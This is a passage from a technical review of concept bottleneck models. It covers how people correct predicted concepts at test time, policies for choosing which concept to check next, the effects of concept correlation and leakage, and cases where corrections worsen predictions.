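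The realignment network can be added in two ways. One trains it after the IntCEM and leaves the original model unchanged. The other trains both together, with a concept loss that averages the usual concept loss and the error in the realigned concepts. This error term compares the realigned concepts before and after the simulated corrections, using the same γ^T weighting as IntCEM's label loss. Both versions improved the results on CUB, and the version trained afterwards also helped on CelebA and AwA2.

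A partial overlap between the two methods could explain the smaller gain in label accuracy, because a head that has learned to predict the species correctly from a few corrected concepts depends less on the other concepts being right. But realignment also improves concepts more than labels in models without IntCEM's training, so this result alone does not prove an overlap. Measuring the overlap would require training one model in all four combinations, with and without simulated corrections and with and without propagation, and comparing the gains in label accuracy.

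### Whether the comparisons are fair

Simulated corrections in training make such a difference that a comparison between two models can be misleading if only one of them had them. The same problem arises if a model is tested without the training it was designed for. The main comparisons with CEMs handle this differently:

| Comparison | New model trained on corrections? | CEM trained on corrections? |
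|---|---|---|
| IntCEM (2023) | Yes, in sequences | Yes, with RandInt |
| SCBM (2024) | No | No |
| Residual SCBM (2026) | Yes, all concepts at once | Yes, with RandInt |

Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained the CEM without RandInt, which is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the covariance but doesn't show how an SCBM compares with a normally trained CEM. CEMs trained without RandInt respond poorly to corrections even on the full version of CUB, so some of the SCBM's advantage after corrections probably comes from leaving RandInt out.

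The comparison also did not completely exclude such training because, under the reasoning behind L_int, the autoregressive model's independently trained head had in effect trained on fully corrected inputs.

The 2026 comparison restored RandInt, and the CEM did much better. On CUB with 22 concepts, the residual SCBM was ahead after a few corrections. When every concept was correct, both models were above 90% and the CEM was slightly ahead. The early lead matters more in practice, because people rarely correct every concept. It also fits the idea that propagation helps most while many concepts are still uncorrected.

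However, the ordinary SCBM in that comparison was trained without L_int, while the residual SCBM was trained with it. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports a residual SCBM trained without the loss, which shows what the extra variables contribute on their own, but it does not report an ordinary SCBM trained with the loss. It also does not include IntCEM, which had outperformed CEMs trained with RandInt three years earlier.

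## Choosing which concept to correct next

An ordering policy is a rule that chooses which concept a person should check next. The choice matters because most concept values are already right. With a stochastic concept bottleneck model, ten checks in random order on a CUB photograph find about 0.5 errors on average. Training on simulated corrections makes a model respond better to each correction, but a person can still spend most of their time confirming correct values.

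The ideal policy would pick the concept with the highest expected gain in label accuracy per unit of the person's effort. If s stands for the answers so far and qᵢ for the effort of checking concept i, that quantity is

[ Σᵥ P(cᵢ = v | x, s) · max_y P(y | x, s, cᵢ = v) − max_y P(y | x, s) ] / qᵢ.

If the probabilities are accurate, max_y P(y | x, s) is the chance that the most likely label is right. Suppose a photograph shows one of two species, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Checking a concept that perfectly separates the two species raises the chance of a right label from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4. The gain per second is twice as large if a person can check the concept in five seconds instead of ten.

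Looking only one step ahead can fail when several concepts are wrong together. In the earlier example, all four yellow concepts are wrong and the label changes only with the third correction, so the first has no immediate gain. Practical policies therefore rank concepts by smoother quantities, such as uncertainty.

### Scoring the concepts

Most policies score each concept and correct the highest-scoring one first. Shin and colleagues compared six ways to compute the score. In the table, p̂ᵢ is the encoder's probability for concept i, ŷ is the head's current prediction, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ are its predictions with the concept set to present or absent. H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question with even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

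| Rule | Score for concept i | Passes through the head |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random number | 1 |
| Most uncertain concept | H(p̂ᵢ) | 1 |
| Largest influence on the label | Σⱼ abs(p̂ᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂p̂ᵢ), summed over the labels j | 3 |
| Expected change in the prediction | (1 − p̂ᵢ) KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + p̂ᵢ KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ) | 2k + 2 for k concepts |
| Expected drop in label uncertainty | H(ŷ) − (1 − p̂ᵢ) H(ŷ₀) − p̂ᵢ H(ŷ₁) | 2k + 2 for k concepts |
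| Largest concept error | abs(p̂ᵢ − cᵢ) | 1 |

The last rule needs the true value cᵢ, so it only serves as a benchmark. (The formula that Shin and colleagues print for the drop in label uncertainty has the opposite sign, which would put the least useful concept first. The table follows their description instead.)

One rule is to correct the most uncertain concept first. If the encoder's probabilities are accurate, this is also the concept it is most likely to have predicted incorrectly. But the rule does not account for the head, so it can pick a concept that has no effect on the predicted label.

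The influence rule uses the head's gradient but multiplies it by the concept's predicted probability, p̂ᵢ. A concept with a probability of 0.02 therefore scores close to zero, even if the head gives it a large weight. If the encoder has confidently missed a yellow belly, the rule ranks that concept near the bottom of the list.

The two expected-value rules consider both how likely each answer is and how it would affect the predicted label. They would give identical scores if the current prediction always equalled the average of the predictions after each possible answer, weighted by probability: ŷ = (1 − p̂ᵢ)ŷ₀ + p̂ᵢŷ₁. Both scores would then equal the mutual information between the concept and the label. A standard model doesn't satisfy this condition because its head applies a nonlinear function to a soft concept value, so the two rules can disagree.

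### How the rules compare

On CUB, the uncertainty rule halves the error with 12 corrections instead of 43. Shin and colleagues also found that after 20 corrections, random order had reduced the error by less than 4% and the uncertainty rule by more than 16%. On SkinCon, a set of skin images with concepts annotated by medical experts, choosing concepts by the expected change in the prediction was the best practical rule, but its advantage over random order was smaller. Correcting the largest concept errors first worked very well on every dataset, which shows how much a policy could improve by better estimating where the errors are.

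No practical rule is best everywhere. On CUB, choosing the concept with the largest expected drop in label uncertainty did worse than choosing at random when the head had been trained on the encoder's estimates. On synthetic data, this rule also did worse than random when each class had distinct concept values, but it was the best practical rule when classes came in groups of ten with similar values.

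The expected-value rules also take more computation. They need 226 passes through the head for the 112 concepts on CUB, though this hardly matters when the head is a single linear layer. Shin and colleagues found that random order could be better value if a person's time cost less than running the network, but they consider this case hypothetical.

When Shin and colleagues corrected concepts in groups, scoring each group by the average score of its concepts, the influence rule no longer beat random order. The uncertainty rule became less efficient per concept, since the 7 groups it needed to halve the error contain roughly 28 concepts. Shin and colleagues suggest that concepts in the same group provide less new information than concepts from different groups. But a person can correct a whole group with one answer, such as the colour of a wing, so 7 questions about groups may take less time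 than 12 about single concepts.

They also let a batch of images share one budget instead of giving each image the same number of corrections. Difficult images could then receive more corrections, which made the shared budget more effective for every rule except the influence rule.

### Weighing uncertainty, influence and cost

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a policy called Cooperative Prediction, or CooP, which includes the cost of asking. It scores each concept by

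α H(p̂ᵢ) + β Iᵢ − γ qᵢ,

where Iᵢ is the concept's influence on the currently predicted label and qᵢ is its cost. They rescale the three quantities to similar ranges and choose the weights α, β and γ on a validation set. CooP recomputes the scores after every answer and stops when the budget runs out.

Subtracting the cost can rank concepts differently from dividing by it. With all the weights equal to 1, subtraction ranks a concept with a benefit of 0.7 and a cost of 0.3 above one with a benefit of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1. But a person could check three concepts like the second for the same budget.

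The printed formula for influence also has a flaw. It is

Iᵢ = | E[P(y = k | cᵢ = v)] − P(y = k) |,

where k is the predicted label and the average is over the possible answers v. Suppose a concept is present with probability 0.6, and label k has a probability of 0.9 if it is present and 0.1 if it is absent. The current probability of k should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The answer would nearly settle the label, but the average after the answer is also 0.58, so the influence is zero. Averaging the sizes of the two changes would give 0.38. In an ablation on CUB, influence alone still beat a fixed order, so the experiments may have used a different formula, or the head's predictions may not average out in this way.

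Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on CUB, the knee x-rays and CheXpert, a set of over 220,000 chest x-rays with 13 concepts taken from radiologists' reports. They mainly compared CooP with a fixed order, built on validation data by repeatedly adding the concept that improved accuracy most. This fixed order beat random order on all three datasets, and CooP beat the fixed order. The size of the advantage is unclear because they put the gain after five answers at 5–10% over competitive baselines in the abstract, but at 20–25% over any fixed order in the results section.

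CooP needs little data because it has only a few weights to tune. It reached its best performance on CUB with less than 20% of the validation images. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was much less reliable. It slightly beat CooP on the knee x-rays after the first few questions, but on CheXpert it did no better than asking about concepts in random order.

For the cost experiments, Chauhan and colleagues gave the concepts on CUB and the knee x-rays random costs between 1 and 7. On CheXpert, they consulted medical experts and set the costs at 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard each concept is to label. Including these costs in the score improved accuracy for the same total cost.

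### Learning the order from an oracle

Chauhan and colleagues also tested an oracle called Skyline, which uses the true label and concepts to pick the correction that most increases the probability of the right label. It did noticeably better than CooP.

The small network in IntCEM, which picks the simulated corrections during training, learns to imitate this oracle. It receives the concept embeddings and a list of the concepts already corrected, and outputs a probability for each possible next concept. For training images, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues can compute Skyline's choice

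c* = argmaxᵢ P(y_true | x, answers so far, true value of cᵢ),

and they penalise the network when it gives c* a low probability. At test time, the network works without the true label or concepts.

With IntCEM, this learned policy was at least as good as CooP and up to about twice as fast. It also beat a network that learned to imitate Skyline only after the rest of the model had finished training. But CooP and the simple uncertainty rule did consistently well on both IntCEMs and ordinary CEMs, so a learned policy is convenient but not essential.

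A network that imitates Skyline may not pick the concept with the highest expected gain. Skyline uses advance knowledge of which predictions are wrong, but the network lacks this and can only estimate which concept Skyline would probably pick. For example, it might favor a concept that Skyline picks in 40% of similar cases and that helps a little each time over one that Skyline picks in 35% of them and that helps a lot.

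Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object that policies based on expected change can favour answers that move probability towards the wrong label. This can happen for a single image, but if the model's probabilities are accurate and it updates them correctly, an answer can't reduce the expected log-probability of the true label. The objection therefore matters most for models whose probabilities are inaccurate or whose heads respond badly to corrections.

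### What correlation changes

Correlation affects the second question more than the first. Suppose concepts A and B always agree in an ambiguous image and each has a probability of 0.5. A third concept, D, is independent of both and has a probability of 0.45. The table shows each concept's uncertainty in bits.

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| After A, with a fixed ranking | Known | 1 | 0.993 |
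| After A, with an updated ranking | Known | 0 | 0.993 |

With a fixed ranking, a person checks A and then B. The second answer adds nothing, so the two answers provide 1 bit of information about the concepts. With an updated ranking, the person checks A and then D, and the two answers provide about 1.99 bits.

In general, the information that an answer about one concept gives about the whole list of concepts equals that concept's entropy. Picking the most uncertain concept is therefore the best single step for learning the concepts, provided that the model updates the probabilities after each answer, but not necessarily for learning the label.

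Skipping B in the example makes sense only if A and B are dependent within an image, not just correlated across the dataset, and the model uses the answer about A to correct B's value. A standard model leaves B at 0.5 in the head's input, so checking B could still improve the label.

Correlation also changes which concept to check first when the rule ranks concepts by their influence on the prediction. Suppose a head gives correlated concepts A and B a weight of 3 each, and D a weight of 4. A rule that changes one concept at a time ranks D first. But if the model also uses the answer about A to update B, that answer affects a total weight of 6. Rules that ignore this propagation therefore undervalue the first question about a group of correlated concepts and overvalue later questions about the same group.

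The best direct evidence comes from Singhi and colleagues, who ranked concepts by uncertainty using either the original predictions or the predictions that their realignment network revises after each answer. The head received the revised concepts in both cases, so only the order of corrections differed. Realignment improved label accuracy even with the fixed ranking, but the gain was much larger with the updated one. Some of the extra gain may be unrelated to correlation, because the network can also correct errors in the encoder's confidence.

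The realignment network also works best with the correction order used in its training. One likely reason is that the uncertainty order leaves confidently predicted concepts until last, so a network trained on it rarely learns how to adjust the other concepts when a person corrects a confident mistake early.

### Whether the uncertainties are accurate

After each correction, a stochastic concept bottleneck model can re-rank the remaining concepts without an extra network, because Gaussian conditioning changes their probabilities. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that correcting the most uncertain concepts first worked much better with this model on CUB than correcting concepts in random order, though random order also helped.

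Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute part of this success to better uncertainty estimates. They evaluated these estimates before any correction, using two scores. Lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true value (0 or 1). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The table gives both scores as percentages.

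| Model | CUB, Brier | CUB, ECE | CIFAR-10, Brier | CIFAR-10, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concept bottleneck model | 3.93 | 2.44 | 10.42 | 4.93 |
| Concept embedding model | 4.04 | 3.25 | 11.06 | 7.11 |
| Autoregressive model | 3.75 | 2.73 | 10.70 | 6.07 |
| SCBM, global covariance | 3.87 | 2.33 | 9.95 | 2.88 |
| SCBM, per-image covariance | 3.64 | 1.85 | 9.84 | 2.22 |

The per-image SCBM had the best scores on both image datasets, but the autoregressive model did better on the synthetic data, with an ECE of 13.5 against 15.6. These scores don't measure how good the resulting order is, because an encoder that is equally overconfident about every concept can still put them in the right order. Calibration matters more for a policy like CooP, which adds uncertainty to other quantities. Chauhan and colleagues therefore adjusted the concept probabilities with isotonic regression, which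 fits an increasing curve from predicted to actual frequencies. They fitted it to training images, where an encoder usually makes fewer errors than on new ones.

Probabilities that are calibrated before the first correction also may not be calibrated afterwards. In the earlier example, the model already considered a yellow belly 95% likely, and confirming it should have left the breast at a probability of 0.45. The confidence-region rule raised it to 0.97, which would move the breast towards the bottom of an uncertainty ranking when it should have stayed near the top.

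### Fixed orders that avoid redundancy

A policy can avoid some redundant questions without updating anything. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) puts the concepts in one order for the whole dataset using mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), a standard method that favours concepts that are informative about the label and penalises those that overlap with concepts already chosen. If yellow belly comes early in the order, yellow breast moves down.

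The paper reports that this order reduces the effort of making corrections by a factor of about ten compared with unordered baselines. Because this kind of order depends on correlations across the dataset, it can't adapt to a photograph in which belly and crown happen to be linked.

The model also has separate label heads trained on the first 8, 16, 32 and so on of the ordered concepts. After 16 corrections, the head that uses only those 16 concepts was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the head that uses all 112. After 32 corrections, the figures were 98.5% and 91.9%. Ignoring the uncorrected concepts was more accurate than combining the encoder's estimates of them with the person's answers. The paper attributes the difference to mixing soft estimates with hard corrections.

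When a model has misclassified an image, its current concept predictions are a better guide to the next correction than a fixed list of important concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) corrected concepts one by one until the label was right. Ranking concepts by potential gain, which uses both the head's weights and the current concept predictions, took fewer corrections than ranking them by each concept's importance alone.

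### Checking combinations of concepts

The rules so far score concepts one at a time, so they can miss concepts that matter only in combination. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the head with a sum of shallow decision trees. The trees take concepts rounded to 0 or 1 and are trained to reproduce the original head's predictions. Of the paths an image follows through the trees, the policy picks the one whose contributions vary most across the labels. A person then checks the concepts on that path, which has at most three.

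This order was much better than both random order and a ranking based on a linear head. The experiments used CUB and TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the backgrounds change between training and test. The tree head was less accurate than the linear head before any correction (75.9% against 79.8% on CUB), but it overtook the linear head after a person checked three paths on CUB and one on TravelingBirds. On TravelingBirds, it needed only 7 paths to match the linear head after 30, although 7 paths can include up to 21 concepts. The two methods also differ in the head and the form of the corrected values, so the difference can't be due to the order alone.

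A smaller test used news articles and restaurant reviews that the model had got wrong. Three PhD students labelled the concepts by hand. The tree-based order corrected more predictions with fewer checks, while the linear ranking did worse than random order. In one case, the model gave a four-star review five stars because it had overrated "customer expectations", a concept the review didn't mention. The tree-based order fixed the rating with its first suggestion, which covered three concepts.

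The linear ranking may have done badly because it multiplies each weight by the predicted concept value. Like the influence rule, it therefore gives a score near zero to a concept that the model has wrongly set to zero.

### Starting at the top of a causal graph

For models with a causal graph, researchers often correct concepts from the top of the graph down instead. De Felice and colleagues go level by level, choosing at random within each level. Chen and Zhao order concepts by depth, which they define as the length of the longest path from a root. Concepts higher up can affect more of the others, so correcting them early should help more. Chen and Zhao acknowledge that this may not be the most efficient order for their model.

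Depth does not account for how uncertain each concept is or how easily a person can judge it. Confirming a cause adds little if the encoder already gives it a probability near 0 or 1. In the earlier x-ray example, the probability was 0.40 for heart failure and 0.38 for fluid around the lungs. If the model treats answers as evidence, the answer about heart failure provides 0.97 bits of information about the concepts and the answer about fluid provides 0.96. The difference is negligible, but fluid is easier to judge because a radiologist can see it on the x-ray, while heart failure has to be inferred.

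### Real people and real effort

Almost all of these tests take the answers from a dataset. Chauhan and colleagues state that they ran no experiments with people, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues leave user studies to future work. In the text experiment, PhD students labelled the concepts but didn't use the system.

Choosing concepts by uncertainty may depend more on a perfect annotator than choosing them at random does. Chauhan and colleagues show a photograph for which the fixed order picks the bill shape and wing colour, while CooP picks the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the wing shape, which the closed wings hide. They present this as a strength because the model can't infer these concepts from the image, but a person may not be able to see them either. The simulated expert can still answer because CUB's labels describe the species.

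As a rough example, suppose the hidden tail colour has a probability of 0.5 and a person gets it right 80% of the time. Their answer provides only about 0.28 bits of information, while an answer about a clearly visible concept with a probability of 0.3, which the person gets right 99% of the time, provides about 0.81 bits. The uncertainty rule would still pick the tail first because its probability is closer to 0.5.

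Concepts also differ in how long they take to check. Shin and colleagues used annotation times recorded in CUB for one of their experiments, but their formula uses the same time for every concept. Chauhan and colleagues let the effort vary between concepts, but they set the values at random on two datasets and used expert judgements on the third. They also assumed that the effort needed to check a concept doesn't depend on earlier answers. In practice, someone who has just looked at a bird's belly can probably check its breast quickly, so redundant questions may take less time than they appear to.

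A policy also makes people spend time on predictions that turn out to be right. If the encoder's probabilities are accurate, even a concept with a probability of 0.5 is wrong only half the time, so on average at least half of the checks under an uncertainty ranking only confirm the prediction. If people instead scanned the list and changed whatever looked wrong, they would make fewer entries but might have to read all 112 predictions. None of these experiments timed people working both ways, so the number of corrections on an intervention curve doesn't show which would be faster.

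## When a correction makes the prediction worse

Correcting a concept to its true value can turn a right label into a wrong one. Intervention curves may not reveal this because they show only the net effect. If a round of corrections raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it may have fixed the labels of 10 images in every hundred and broken none, or fixed 15 and broken 5. The harm is obvious only when a curve dips, which means the corrections broke more labels than they fixed.

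Several published curves do dip. Correlated concepts offer a number of possible explanations, but few experiments have tested them directly.

### Weights that the training data leave open

Suppose two concepts, c₁ and c₂, have the same value in every training image, while a third, c₃, varies independently. Two linear heads predict a species whenever their score is positive:

Head A: 5c₁ − c₂ + 3c₃ − 2.5

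Head B: 2c₁ + 2c₂ + 3c₃ − 2.5

Whenever c₁ = c₂, both scores equal 4c₁ + 3c₃ − 2.5, so the heads make identical predictions on every training image. They differ once a person corrects one of the two concepts. Suppose a test image contains all three, but the encoder has missed c₁ and c₂:

| Values passed to the head | Score, head A | Score, head B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), no corrections | +0.5 | +0.5 |
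| (0, 1, 1), c₂ corrected | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| (1, 1, 1), c₁ corrected too | +4.5 | +4.5 |

Head A predicts the right label at first, the wrong one after one true correction, and the right one again after the second. Its negative weight on c₂ caused no errors in training because the large weight on c₁ always offset it. Head B predicts the right label throughout.

Any two weights on c₁ and c₂ that add up to 4 fit the training data equally well. In this example, correcting c₂ first makes the predicted label wrong whenever the weight on c₂ is below −0.5. Weight decay prevents this by penalising the sum of squared weights, which is 8 for weights of 2 and 2 but 26 for weights of 5 and −1. Even without weight decay, training that starts from small weights keeps the two nearly equal.

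Concepts that *almost* always agree are a more plausible source of trouble. The few images in which they differ determine how the head divides the weight between them, so noise in those images can have a large effect. In an ordinary linear regression on two concepts with equal variance and a correlation of r, the estimated difference between the weights has (1 + r)/(1 − r) times the variance of their estimated sum, or 99 times when r is 0.98.

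Real datasets can leave much about a head's weights undetermined. As *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* notes, AwA2 assigns its 85 concepts by class, so a head trained on the true values receives only 50 different lists of concepts. A linear head learns 85 weights and a constant for each class, so there are at least 36 independent ways to change these 86 numbers without changing any score in training. Yet Singhi and colleagues found that independently trained models responded to corrections on AwA2 at least as well as sequential ones. Ordinary training usually seems to avoid weights like those of head A, so the example proves only that this harm is possible.

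Besides weight decay, there are two remedies. One is to simulate corrections during training, which gives the head inputs such as (0, 1, 1) with the right label and rules out head A. The other is propagation, which works without changing the head. If correcting c₂ also updates c₁, the input goes straight from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1), and head A's score rises from +0.5 to +4.5.

Even with good weights, a correction can make the prediction worse. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are present and c₃ is absent, but the encoder gets all three wrong and outputs (0, 0, 1). Both heads still give a score of +0.5, so the label is correct. Correcting c₃ changes the concepts to (0, 0, 0) and the score to −2.5, which makes the label wrong. No choice of weights would prevent this, because any head that fits the training data must classify (0, 0, 0) as negative. Propagation would not help either, because c₃ is independent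 of the other two. The person has to correct c₁ and c₂ as well.

### Overwriting more than one concept's information

In a jointly trained model with soft concepts, the value for one concept can also carry information about another. Suppose two species both have yellow bellies, but only the second also has a yellow breast. The encoder might output 0.7 for "yellow belly" on the first species and 0.9 on the second. Both values count as "present", so the concept is accurate. The head can still use the difference, for example by predicting the second species if

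10 × (belly value − 0.8)

is positive. For a bird of the first species, the score is −1 and the label is right. When a person confirms that the belly is yellow, the value changes from 0.7 to 1 and the score to +2, so the model predicts the second species. The person's answer was true, but it erased the evidence about the breast.

The usual training loss permits this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that each output has to predict its own concept, but nothing prevents it from also encoding other concepts or unlisted features of the image. In the paper's experiments, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of a standard model. The paper attributes this to leaked information about unlisted features, not about other listed concepts. On CUB, however, the unlisted features were also bird attributes. The models were trained on 12 groups of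 attributes, and the paper measured what their outputs revealed about the other 15.

Its remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty that pulls each concept's output towards a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Corrections use the same targets. An output that always matched its target would carry no information beyond whether the concept is present. The table shows how much the outputs reveal about unlisted attributes beyond what the true listed concepts reveal, as a percentage of the total uncertainty about those attributes. It also shows label accuracy before any correction.

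| Model | CUB, leakage | CUB, label accuracy | CIFAR-10, leakage | CIFAR-10, label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.8% | 77.6% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 3.4% | 78.3% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 2.8% | 77.4% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 2.4% | 73.5% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

The models with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, particularly when some concepts remained uncorrected. But the weak penalty reduced leakage on CUB by less than the variation between runs, so reduced leakage may not be the main reason. The improvement could instead come from the fixed targets, which keep corrected values close to those the encoder normally produces.

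*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* takes a similar approach. Its training objective is to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C),

where X is the image, Z the encoder's internal features, C the concept values and Y the label. The last term penalises information about the image in the concept values, while the others reward concept values that match the features and predict the label. On CUB and AwA2, the experimenters corrected random groups of concepts. Soft, jointly trained models showed pronounced dips partway through, which the paper attributes to leakage. With the penalty, accuracy rose with each additional group.

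The paper also measured leakage across concepts almost directly, using the Oracle Impurity Score, which is high when the concept values predict each other better than the true concepts do. For the soft joint model on CUB, the penalty lowered the score from 4.69 to about 2.0. Label accuracy before correction rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%, whereas the strong penalty in the minimal model reduced accuracy.

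One set of results is hard to reconcile with the steady curves. On CUB, the paper reports an area under the curve of 54.4 for the soft joint model and 65.6 for one of the regularised versions. By the paper's formula, this area is the average accuracy after corrections, yet both figures are below the accuracies reported without any correction. A curve that only rises cannot average less than its starting point, so the experiments presumably used different models or settings. The regularised version's advantage disappeared when 64 concepts were replaced with random ones. The area was then 32.1 without the penalty and 30.5 with it.

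These experiments show both dips and leakage across concepts in the same kind of model, but they don't prove that the leakage causes the dips. The dips could also come from leaked information about the label, or from corrected values that the encoder rarely produces. One test would be to remove only the information about the breast from the "yellow belly" value and then repeat the corrections.

Hard concepts are a simpler remedy, since a value limited to 0 or 1 cannot carry extra information the way a choice between 0.7 and 0.9 can. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck*, the autoregressive and stochastic models, which both use hard concepts, largely avoided the rise in error. But models with hard concepts lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. On CIFAR-10, the stochastic model classified 62.3% of images correctly, compared with 73.8% for the standard model.

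### Leaked information on unfamiliar images

Concept embedding models have almost the opposite problem. A correction selects the "present" or "absent" embedding, but the network computes both from the image, so the extra information survives. This helps on ordinary photographs, but on a photograph unlike any in the training data, the selected embedding may be unlike any vector the head received in training, so even a correct answer may reach the head in a distorted form.

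*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) studies corrections on data that differ from the training data, and its title suggests that leaked information can be harmful in this setting. Correlated errors could make the problem worse. If an unusual background distorts the embeddings for the belly, breast and underparts together, correcting the belly leaves the other two distorted, and the belly's embedding still depends on the background.

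Hard concepts also prevent this, with the same loss of accuracy. Ideally, a model would use the extra information on familiar images and ignore it on unfamiliar ones, but it would need a reliable way to tell them apart.

### Neighbours that move the wrong way

The percentile rule can lower the logit of a concept that a person has just confirmed. In an SCBM, Gaussian conditioning then lowers the logits of positively correlated concepts too.

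Suppose the encoder gives "yellow belly" a logit of 3.2 and the 95th percentile is 2.5. Confirming the yellow belly then lowers its logit by 0.7. If the belly and breast logits have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the breast logit falls by 0.56. If the breast logit started at −0.5, the probability of a yellow breast drops from 0.38 to 0.26, even though a yellow belly is evidence for a yellow breast. The lower belly logit doesn't affect the head's input for the belly, which is set to exactly 1.

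This can happen often with rare concepts. 5% of the training images lie above the 95th percentile, and if the encoder ranks images well, nearly all of these contain the concept. They make up about a tenth of the images that contain the concept if it is present in half the training set, but about half of them if it is present in only 10%. Confirming a concept that rare would then push its neighbours in the wrong direction about half the time, though often only slightly.

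The results on AwA2 may be an example. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the residual SCBM's concept ROC-AUC fell slightly after the first corrections and then recovered, on both the full and the reduced concept lists. The ordinary SCBM showed a similar dip on the full list. Both models used the percentile rule and corrected concepts in random order.

The paper does not explain the dip. The percentile rule is a plausible cause, but this is conjecture. The concept ROC-AUC was already above 99%, so most random corrections must have confirmed predictions that were already right, many of them probably very confident. But on CUB, where the models used the same rule, corrections markedly improved the residual SCBM's concept predictions. An inaccurate covariance learned on AwA2 could also explain the dip. When the encoder is almost always right, updating its other predictions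 can improve them only slightly and could make them much worse.

The dip was also in the concept predictions, not the label predictions. On AwA2, the residual SCBM's label accuracy still responded to corrections, but on the full list it stayed below that of a linear classifier given the true concepts, even when every concept was corrected.

The confidence-region rule always moves the neighbours in the right direction, but it can move them too far. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found it more effective than the percentile rule on CUB, but Hoffmann and colleagues later found this advantage only when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. Exact conditioning should get both the direction and the size of the shift right. Repeating the AwA2 experiment with the confidence-region rule or exact conditioning would show whether the percentiles caused the dip.

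### A head that does not match its encoder

Independent training usually makes a model respond better to corrections, but one of the clearest dips in performance occurred with an independently trained head. Vandenhirtz and colleagues saw it when they corrected the autoregressive model's concepts on CIFAR-100, using 892 concepts labelled by CLIP. They think the dip probably occurred because the head was poorly aligned with the concept predictors, given CLIP's noisy labels. They trained the head separately because sampling the concepts in sequence during training would have been too slow.

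This explanation makes sense because the head learned from complete lists of CLIP labels. Before any correction, it receives a list sampled from the concept predictors. After a few corrections, it receives a mixture of CLIP labels and sampled values, which may match neither kind of list. With 892 overlapping concepts, the training data may also leave many of the head's weights poorly determined, as in the example of head A. The dip was measured experimentally and averaged over three runs, but its cause is inferred.

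Vandenhirtz and colleagues report no such dip for their SCBMs, which train the encoder and head together, so the head learns from sampled concepts, including combinations in which normally correlated concepts disagree. SCBMs also propagate corrections differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training. An SCBM with an independently trained head would be a better test.

Training the head only on the encoder's estimates can cause a different mismatch. Suppose two soft values respond to the same patch of yellow and the same lighting:

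ĉ₁ = c + u and ĉ₂ = 0.2c + u.

Here c is 1 if the patch is yellow and 0 if not, and u is the effect of the lighting. A head can cancel the lighting by computing 1.25(ĉ₁ − ĉ₂), which equals c. Suppose a person sees a yellow patch in normal light (u = 0) and corrects ĉ₂ from 0.2 to 1. The head's result falls from 1 to 0, which removes the evidence for yellow. Correcting ĉ₁ as well does not restore it.

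Weight decay wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the negative weight improves predictions during training. Real heads are presumably much less extreme, since sequential models on CUB generally improve with corrections. Simulated corrections address both kinds of mismatch by training the head on mixtures of estimated and true values.

### When the person is wrong

Unlike a simulated expert, a real person makes mistakes. People missed 6% of the altered attributes in Bader and colleagues' test, while Koh and colleagues' sequential encoder gets 3.4% of concept values wrong on CUB. If a person with a 6% error rate replaced all 112 values for an image, the number of errors would rise from about 3.8 to 6.7. The comparison is rough because the two error rates come from different images and use different definitions of a correct value. It still suggests that people should focus on the concepts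 the encoder is least sure of.

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested wrong corrections by assigning incorrect values to selected concepts. Even slight errors caused a pronounced additional loss of accuracy. The paper also found that true corrections could not fully repair a model trained on noisy concept labels with any of the three ordering policies tested. By comparison, a model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy when every concept was corrected.

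Models that respond well to true corrections may also be more vulnerable to false ones. Huang and colleagues compared both kinds of correction on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, using a standard model trained with an extra loss that encourages its image filters to form separate groups. On CUB, true corrections helped this model almost as much as they helped an ordinary concept bottleneck model, and more than they helped a concept embedding model. But when every correction was false, it lost more accuracy than the concept embedding model. The pattern was similar on the other two datasets, although each result comes from a single training run.

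Huang and colleagues did not use propagation, which could spread a mistake further. Consider again the head that gives four yellow concepts a weight of 2 each and predicts "yellow warbler" if the total exceeds 5. The bird is dull, and the encoder has correctly set all four concepts to 0. A person then mistakes a patch of sunlight for a yellow belly:

| | Score (total minus 5) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
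| Before the mistake | −5 | Not a yellow warbler |
| After the mistake, without propagation | −3 | Not a yellow warbler |
| After the mistake, with full propagation | +3 | Yellow warbler |

Redundancy among the concepts keeps a single correction from changing the label, whether the correction is right or wrong. With full propagation, a single correction decides the label. In this example, full propagation therefore improves accuracy only if the person misjudges the belly less often than the encoder gets all four concepts wrong together.

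Existing experiments do not show how serious this is in practice. Sui and colleagues chose the most damaging concepts to reverse in a model with propagation, and their results do not show how many labels the same changes would have made wrong without propagation. Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave human uncertainty to future work. Singhi and colleagues' realignment network cannot reject a person's mistake, because the person's answers override its output.

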